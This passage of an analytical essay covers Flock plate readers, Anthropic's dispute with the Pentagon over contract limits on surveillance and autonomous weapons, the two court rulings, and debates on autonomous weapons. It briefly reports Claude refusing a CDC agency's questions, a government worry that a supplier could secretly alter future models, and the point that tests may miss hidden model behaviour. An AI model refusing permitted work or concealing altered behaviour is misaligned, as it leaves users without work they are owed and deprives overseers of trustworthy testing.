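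A city can leave Flock and still use plate readers. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Denver has switched to Axon, a competitor, with new rules on how long data is kept and on sharing it with federal authorities. The council of Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 in November not to renew its Flock contracts, but the mayor wants to ask the police about other suppliers.

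### When a new use is legitimate

Columbia's police chief, Jill Schlude, told residents that they had to have "some level of trust" in the people running the department, according to KBIA's *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (2026). That is reasonable to ask when her own officers are doing the searches, but once a city shares its data, its residents also have to trust police chiefs in other places whom they don't know.

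Flock replies that its customers own the data and decide who can use it. Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had hoped lawmakers would make the company's optional safeguards compulsory, and that Flock acted because they hadn't. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the changes but said the law should require such safeguards, so that the public doesn't have to rely on one company.

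A new use can be legitimate even if nobody thought of it when the city bought the cameras. A council that approved them for finding stolen cars can hold a public vote to allow searches for kidnappers, and a judge can issue a warrant for a particular search. In both cases, someone with authority considers the new purpose before the police act on it. But a council can decide only for its own cameras and officers, so its vote can't determine how another city's data may be used.

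Flock supports state rules and independent audits but opposes a general warrant requirement, which its policy director, Andrea Korb, says would burden officers and make the cameras much less effective. Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, who is working on a bill in Utah, replies in TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) that audits find violations only after they happen, while warrants could prevent them. Her bill would make an exception for emergencies. Under such a rule, the Texas deputies could have searched at once if they really believed the woman was bleeding to death, but to look for evidence against her they would have had to tell a judge what crime they were investigating.

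Some judges are considering whether the Constitution requires police to get a warrant. Freedom Bunker's *The Most Challenging We’ve Faced* (2026), a repost on a news-aggregation site, reports that a federal judge ruled in October that a police search of Flock's network was unconstitutional. It also reports that a Colorado judge found on 30 November that Boulder's cameras may amount to a warrantless search even before officers look up a plate. If other courts adopted the Colorado judge's view, cities would have to justify recording every passing car as well as how police later use the records.

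## Anthropic and the Pentagon: use limits written into a contract

Flock lets its customers decide what officers may search for. A supplier can also forbid certain uses in its contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on two such limits when it worked with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from military work. One court has since ruled against the government and another for it, under different laws.

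### Earlier promises by Google and OpenAI

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to pick out objects in drone video, and has since grown into a system that recommends targets. Google helped with the early work. After thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, it decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

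Google removed that promise in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies should work with governments that share democratic values, including on national security.

OpenAI had loosened its own rules a year earlier. Until January 2024, its usage policy (the rules customers accept when they use its models) banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The new version still forbade customers to develop or use weapons with the models, but dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old ban had covered a lot of military work that had little to do with killing, such as running payrolls and repairing trucks.

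Nobody outside the two companies could stop them from changing these rules. Google's employees could protest or resign, but the principles gave them no legal right to hold the company to its promise. A contract is more binding while it lasts, but a customer that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign the next one.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

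Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than its commercial customers. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

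The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

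Both sides said they didn't want the forbidden uses, which makes it harder to see why they fought over the wording. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

An "all lawful uses" clause allows whatever is legal at the time of use, so its scope changes when the law does. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The main restraint on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can amend or waive. The clause also lets the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. A use that the contract explicitly forbids stays forbidden until both parties agree to change the contract, even if Congress or the Pentagon later permits it.

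### From negotiation to exclusion

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December until early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department.

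He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

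On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. He formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

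Less is public about the terms other companies accepted. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was criticizing a rival at a bad time for his own company. Hegseth's January order suggests that any new supplier had to accept the lawful-use clause, perhaps with technical safeguards. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors and was putting OpenAI and Google models on its classified networks.

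### Reliability and privacy

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake might kill people. He told the Pentagon that he respected its operational expertise and had based his proposals on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail.

The Pentagon could answer that it has its own evidence. It tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before using it, and it knows the battlefield better than a software company does. Anthropic's argument would also weaken as its models improved. If a later Claude passed every relevant test, the company would need another reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons.

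The argument against surveillance applies even if Claude makes no mistakes. Anthropic has said that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Amodei also argued that lawmakers hadn't written existing law with AI in mind. For example, an official may lawfully read what one person posts in public. A model could read what everybody posts, combine it with records the government already holds and compile a file on each citizen. Each step might be legal, but officials could never have produced the result by hand, and a more capable model would make the problem worse.

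### Elected authority and software that refuses

The government's first argument is that it should make the decision, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A company with different politics from Anthropic's could also refuse to let the military use its product for something most citizens support.

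The second argument is that a supplier's limits could disrupt military operations. Suppose a ship's crew uses an AI system to sort incoming drones and assign defences to them, and the model stops because it classifies this as forbidden autonomous warfare. The crew may have only seconds to take over. Michael also complained that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could telephone to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for a company to return a call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

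Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A refusal to sell falls well short of a veto if the customer can buy something similar elsewhere. It would be closer to a veto if only one company made a good enough model, or if contractors had built that model into equipment the military couldn't quickly replace. Hegseth said both that Claude was exquisite and that he had many other suppliers. The Pentagon's quick transition supports the second claim.

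The practical argument also confuses two kinds of limit. A contract term restricts what the customer may do, but it doesn't make software stop working. Claude refuses a task because of how Anthropic trained it, and it could still refuse if the contract allowed all lawful uses. Government lawyers partly accepted this. They told the California court that, whatever the Pentagon's rights under the contract, Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views, a risk that signing the clause would not have removed.

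### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 over fears of attacks on military computer systems. The company challenged the designation under that law, and the wider bans, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

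The First Amendment protects speech from government retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found that the government hadn't proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years without calling them a risk, and the private negotiations were polite. It threatened a designation only after newspapers had covered the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press" as one reason the risk had increased.

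The government replied that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded instead that officials were pursuing a deal in private while making an example of the company in public. The continued talks are strong evidence that officials didn't fear sabotage, since few people would seek a contract with a company they expected to sabotage its software. They are weaker evidence about whether speech or the refusal itself provoked the punishment, because officials might have used the designation only to force Anthropic to accept their terms.

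Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, as Fifth Amendment due process normally requires. If asked, the company could have corrected Michael's main technical claim within days. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government later dropped the claim.

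The remaining argument was about trust, because each side wanted the other to accept a risk it could not fully check. The government said it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its future models. Michael had earlier asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon to keep to lawful uses.

Finally, the designation violated section 3252 itself. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin found that a supplier who openly argues about contract terms doesn't fit this definition. The secretary must also conclude that no milder measure would work, and the record didn't show which milder measures, if any, he had considered.

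### The ruling in Washington

The other law Hegseth used was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under this law can challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during an active conflict.

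On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach".

The judges differed mainly over motive. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and doesn't use the word "adversary". The majority therefore concluded that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes its view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's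 good intentions. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had applied a different law that does require a bad motive. Henderson thought both laws required a bad motive.

Once motive was irrelevant, the government needed much less evidence, because it only had to show that the secretary's fear was reasonable. The majority also resolved doubts about the law in his favour because the case concerned national security. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two incidents the court relied on. In the first, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the second, the majority accepted that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

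Lin's account makes both incidents look less serious. In the first, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had made a remark about an operation to another software company. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of its tools.

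The majority's broader point is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and it would train any future version the Pentagon received. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the court for treating possible future updates as enough. The Pentagon would test a new model before using it, but the research on unlearning found that tests don't always reveal what has been hidden in a model rather than removed from it. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's and Google's models too, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque.

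| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When must the company get a chance to respond? | Before the designation | Afterwards is enough, with prompt notice |
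| Outcome | Lin cancelled the designation and blocked the wider bans | The Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic |

Motive explains why the rulings under the two statutes differ, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both courts considered the same dispute but reached different conclusions about why the government acted. One partial explanation is that Lin also had to judge the presidential order and the ban on private dealings, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The order and the ban went far beyond protecting military software, and officials had announced them in openly hostile terms.

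### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who had shown no hostility. It also argued that Congress had required notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion.

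The America First Policy Institute urged the court to refuse. Its brief used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI against the company (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government filed its opposition, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek (2026)).

That is hard to reconcile with how widely the ruling could apply. If a secretary can exclude a supplier without showing that the supplier is hostile, other software companies that negotiate with the Pentagon have reason to worry about refusing its terms. The government's best reply is that the 2018 law still requires a reasonable fear about the product, so a dispute over price, for instance, wouldn't be enough.

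The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant such petitions.

The exclusion remains in force. It stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in unrelated work, and other federal agencies can still buy Claude. The exclusion's exact reach is unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon hadn't yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

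Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not have survived the original ban on dealing with any military contractor.

### Who would notice a breach

The court record describes the two limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses its models. Suppose the Pentagon had accepted the limits, and an analyst on a classified network then asked Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans. Claude might refuse. If it didn't, the software that monitors Claude Gov would give the request a risk score but couldn't block it, and Anthropic would see neither the request nor the score.

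The analyst's colleagues and the Pentagon's inspectors would be best placed to notice the breach, but they work for the party that broke the contract. The contractor running the platform might notice too, but it would have to report its own customer. Anthropic would most likely find out from a leak or a news report, which is how the public learned about the licence-plate searches for ICE.

Even asking about a use can hurt a supplier. The executive's remark about an operation led to no attempt to stop it, yet Michael cited the episode as evidence that Anthropic was hostile. A supplier that knows this will hesitate to ask whether its customer is keeping to the terms.

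The Pentagon insists on better protection when it is the one at risk, such as the audit rights in its guidance on programming tools. Anthropic had no comparable right over the Pentagon. A stronger contract could require the department to keep logs and let an independent inspector with a security clearance read them. The inspector could tell the company whether a breach had occurred without revealing any details of operations. This wouldn't put a company in the chain of command, though the Pentagon might still object to inspections required by a supplier's terms.

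### What a supplier could do about it

If Anthropic did discover a breach, it couldn't shut Claude down. A model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change by itself, and the company can't alter it from outside. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, which would matter more as the old one fell behind, but this would have little effect on a surveillance programme that already worked well enough.

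The company could also go to court, but it would need evidence from a classified system. The government can ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and sometimes this ends the case. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court found that it couldn't settle the parties' claims without exposing such secrets, so it left both sides where they had been before they sued.

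Even if Anthropic won, the usual remedy for a broken contract is money for the party that suffered a loss. The people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, but they never signed the contract. They might have claims under the Constitution or privacy law, but they generally couldn't sue to enforce Anthropic's terms. Oregon's law on plate readers is stronger in this respect because it lets residents sue companies that misuse the data.

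So far, the two limits have had their greatest effect before any breach, when Anthropic's refusal to remove them turned a private negotiation into a public argument about surveillance and weapons. But the refusal didn't restrict what the Pentagon could do with other companies' models. A limit in one supplier's contract protects people only if the customer needs that supplier or if its competitors insist on the same limit. Competitors have a commercial reason not to insist, since each can win the work by agreeing to drop the limit.

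### Whether Congress should set the limits

A third view is that Anthropic and the Pentagon shouldn't settle these questions by contract. The digital-rights group EFF filed briefs supporting Anthropic but argues that Americans' protection from surveillance shouldn't depend on closed talks between military officials and a company. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF's Matthew Guariglia blames Congress for leaving people to rely on the whims of private firms. He also notes that Lin didn't decide whether a company's choice of permitted uses is itself protected speech.

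A statute would meet the strongest objection to Anthropic's position, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid a limit by changing suppliers. Congress could also give its committees or an inspector general access to classified records, which no supplier can do. And it could set an exact limit on how much data about Americans an agency may combine, so programmers wouldn't have to guess what counts as mass surveillance.

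Congress may not act, though, or may act badly. Its existing rules on autonomous weapons mostly require the Pentagon to report what it has done. A law that lists forbidden uses can also fall behind the technology, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance law. A company can revise its terms faster than Congress can change a law, and it may know about a new danger months before a committee holds a hearing.

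For that reason, contracts could still be useful where the law has gaps. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to argue for such terms in public, but she also wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work. A supplier that wants to keep a limit Congress hasn't passed therefore risks losing sales to those contractors for that work, as well as its own contract.

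## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

A treaty might keep autonomous weapons out of a country's armed forces, which one supplier's contract can't do. Diplomats have been discussing such a treaty in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states agreed to draw up rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

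Some reasons for a treaty are practical, such as the danger that the weapons will hit civilians. Others are moral objections that would still apply if the weapons almost never hit the wrong target.

### Who is to blame when the weapon decides

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft hasn't broken down. It detects the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to blame, which he thinks rules out such weapons altogether. His argument runs roughly as follows:

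1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime for a soldier, the only candidates for blame are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for a decision they neither intended nor could predict.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander for a decision that the commander's orders didn't determine.
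5. It makes no sense to blame the weapon, because nobody can punish a machine.
6. So nobody can fairly take the blame.
7. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow sets aside cases of careless or malicious programming, where the programmers would be to blame. If the makers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it bought the aircraft. The makers also built it to learn and to handle situations they hadn't foreseen. Sparrow compares blaming them for its decisions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

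Commanders are already responsible for weapons that may go astray, such as artillery shells. But the more a weapon picks its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine whom it kills, and Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible for those deaths.

Sparrow thinks that dismantling the aircraft would not punish it, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer. He adds that a machine that could suffer would be so like a person that sending it to war would be little better than sending a soldier. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too immature to take full blame but independent enough that nobody else controls everything they do. The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow, since we blame the adults who send children to fight.

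The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise is very demanding. If a well-maintained bomb misses because a part fails, and nobody was at fault, we don't usually conclude that the whole war is unjust. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare autonomous weapons to bridges and other engineered products, for which society decides in advance how much risk of failure to tolerate.

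Sparrow would say that his aircraft didn't fail, since it chose to kill the soldiers. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that description is right. If the attack is a software defect, the ordinary rules on defective weapons apply and most of the gap disappears, but those rules don't fit if the aircraft decided to attack as a pilot would. No weapon in use today clearly makes such decisions, so the argument applies better to future weapons than to present ones.

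### Ways to fill the gap

Military law has a rule of command responsibility, much like the United Nations principle that senior police officers must answer for unlawful force they should have prevented. The rule doesn't transfer easily to machines, because a program can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent. A commander can still be directly guilty of launching a weapon that was likely to hit civilians. But a court probably shouldn't convict a commander who had good test results and followed the training if the weapon then did something nobody predicted, so direct guilt covers only some of the cases that command responsibility misses.

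Another reply is that the state can be held responsible for what the weapon does, even if no individual is guilty. Under international law, states are responsible for the conduct of their armed forces and owe compensation for violations. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of fault, which resembles Aguirre's plan to make AI developers strictly liable. Victims would get money, and armies would have a reason to buy safer weapons. However, victims may find no court with jurisdiction over the state, and a payment from taxpayers doesn't satisfy people who think somebody should be punished.

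Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they liken to signing a blank cheque. A general who might go to prison for a robot's actions would want to see its test results before agreeing to this. But agreeing to be punished doesn't make someone guilty, so if the general had done everything right, the court would be punishing an innocent person.

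The diplomats in Geneva have taken a simpler position. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that prepared the 2026 decisions, says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It requires a responsible human chain of command, and investigations when something goes wrong. Under this draft, people must answer for the weapons, but possibly none of them will have been at fault. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that accountability is possible only if people keep meaningful control. In effect, the campaign accepts Sparrow's worry about commanders and wants to prevent the situation that causes it.

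### The dignity objection

Some people would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill even if it never broke the law and a general had agreed to answer for it. *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has called these weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* names Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, as the first UN expert to warn about them.

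Heyns argued in 2013 that a machine can't understand what it means to end a life. A person who decides to kill can recognise the victim as another human being, and might hold back out of mercy. A program only checks whether the sensor data match a description. On this view, the program treats the victim as an object, which is an insult even when the killing is lawful.

Critics reply that there has never been much dignity in war. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the people it will kill. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether death by an autonomous weapon violates dignity any more than death by other weapons does. A soldier who kills out of hatred recognises his victim as human, but this hardly makes the death more dignified.

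Defenders can answer that the artillery crew, or its commander, decided to attack that place at that time, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon may have decided only what kind of thing to attack. That difference is real, but it applies to landmines too. Most countries have banned mines designed to kill people, though largely because of the civilians they maim. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey (2019) warns that "dignity" has so many meanings that campaigners shouldn't rest their case on it alone.

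The dignity objection is hardest to defend if the machine would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. A villager who survived as a result would probably not mind the indignity to the enemy. The objection doesn't apply to weapons that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks autonomous weapons could save civilian lives. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until the target has been clearly identified, even if the enemy destroys it first. It doesn't get frightened, tired or angry, and it won't take revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. If it works alongside soldiers, it could also record and report any crimes they commit.

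Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey in Iraq, in which US Army doctors questioned more than 1,700 soldiers and marines. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The troops were reporting their own behaviour, so the true rate of mistreatment may be higher.

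To show how a machine might do better, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the weapon's software that checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire. It blocks any attack that violates the laws of war or the rules for the mission, and allows only attacks that the weapon's orders call for. It then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the importance of the target, and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce the harm. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated it in computer simulations.

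The simulations gave the governor facts that a real weapon would have to determine itself. If the sensors misidentify a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the governor will approve an unlawful attack even though it applies its rules correctly. Recognising surrender, injury or a civilian who has briefly joined the fighting is much harder than recognising a tank. Judging proportionality is harder still, because there is no agreed scale for converting military advantage into a number of civilian lives.

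Experience with air defence is also discouraging. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question this. The case shows that a machine without fear can still kill the wrong people, although it isn't a clean test of Arkin's claim because people were supervising the batteries.

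Arkin's critics add that a soldier can refuse an unlawful order. The governor could block one too, but whoever controls the software could change its rules, much as the drug-discovery team reversed the scoring of toxicity in MegaSyn. An army could then copy the change to every robot it owned, whereas one soldier's bad judgement doesn't spread to other soldiers in that way.

Arkin has in mind narrow missions, such as finding snipers, and doesn't claim that robots are ready to replace infantry. He has supported a moratorium until the machines can do better than people. To find out whether they can, researchers would need to compare the errors of robots and soldiers in similar conditions, and no such field trial seems to be public. Governments use the argument anyway. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate spoke of "big advantages" that could make these weapons less harmful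 under the laws of war, according to an unofficial, automatically generated transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What makes human control meaningful

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 made "meaningful human control" a common phrase in the debate. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the group, describes the process that needs controlling, in which sensors collect data, software analyses it, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met. This happens within an "envelope" of time and space in which nobody intervenes. The larger the envelope, the more circumstances can change after the last human decision.

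Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks. She would want it to spare a tank whose crew was waving a white flag. If the drone can't detect surrender, its behaviour doesn't track her reasons, even if it attacks the type of vehicle she specified.

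The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An untrained conscript who launches a drone doesn't meet this condition, but a trained commander might, and so might a designer who knew how the army would use the drone.

This kind of control does not require a person to approve each shot, nor does such approval guarantee it. An operator who approves every suggestion within seconds may not know why the system made it, a particular worry with software that recommends targets. A system that acts alone could meet both conditions if its task were simple enough. The tracing condition also addresses Sparrow's argument, because an army that satisfied it would always have somebody to blame. The account's weakness is that an inspector would struggle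 to test whether a weapon tracks moral reasons, or to say whose reasons count when the designer and the commander disagree.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of meaningful human control. Human judgment does not guarantee control, because a commander may carefully judge that an attack is lawful, launch the weapon and then be unable to call it back when a school bus arrives. The directive's 2023 text limits this danger by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get an operator's input. The weapon must also have controls that trained operators can readily understand.

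Those rules resemble parts of the tracking and tracing conditions, so the two approaches differ less than their slogans do. But the directive doesn't require a weapon to respond to every morally relevant change, and the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate, whereas campaigners want a treaty to set the minimum.

### How the proposed rules limit function

Most proposals have two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest. The December 2025 draft would have banned weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as those laws require. Both bans mostly restate existing law. The draft's limits are more concrete. Under them, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

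The draft also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time or make it destroy itself, and for people to approve significant changes to its mission. It would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. States had agreed to this wording only provisionally, and some of it was later removed.

In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) goes further and recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only because of how people are using it, for instance if fighters are shooting from it. Software may recognise a tank by its shape, but to determine what is happening inside a house, it would need the kind of understanding that critics say Arkin's robots lack.

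These are limits on function, unlike the duties in the EU AI Act that depend on intended purpose. On 4 September the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded its understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. An arms company therefore couldn't take a drone out of the category by advertising it as remotely piloted if the drone could also find and attack targets on its own.

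The definition leaves out attacks in which personnel have chosen the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to hit, the weapon falls under the definition. In Just Security's example of the drone swarm, the initial attack on one formation of tanks therefore seems to fall outside the definition, but it is unclear whether the definition applies once the tanks scatter.

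### A gun that shoots only at missiles

Defensive guns on warships show how these limits work in practice. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that fires about 75 rounds a second at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in

1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds.

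A faster missile, travelling at 900 metres per second, takes less than two seconds. An officer has no time to study each target and approve the shot, so the crew can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it fires by itself.

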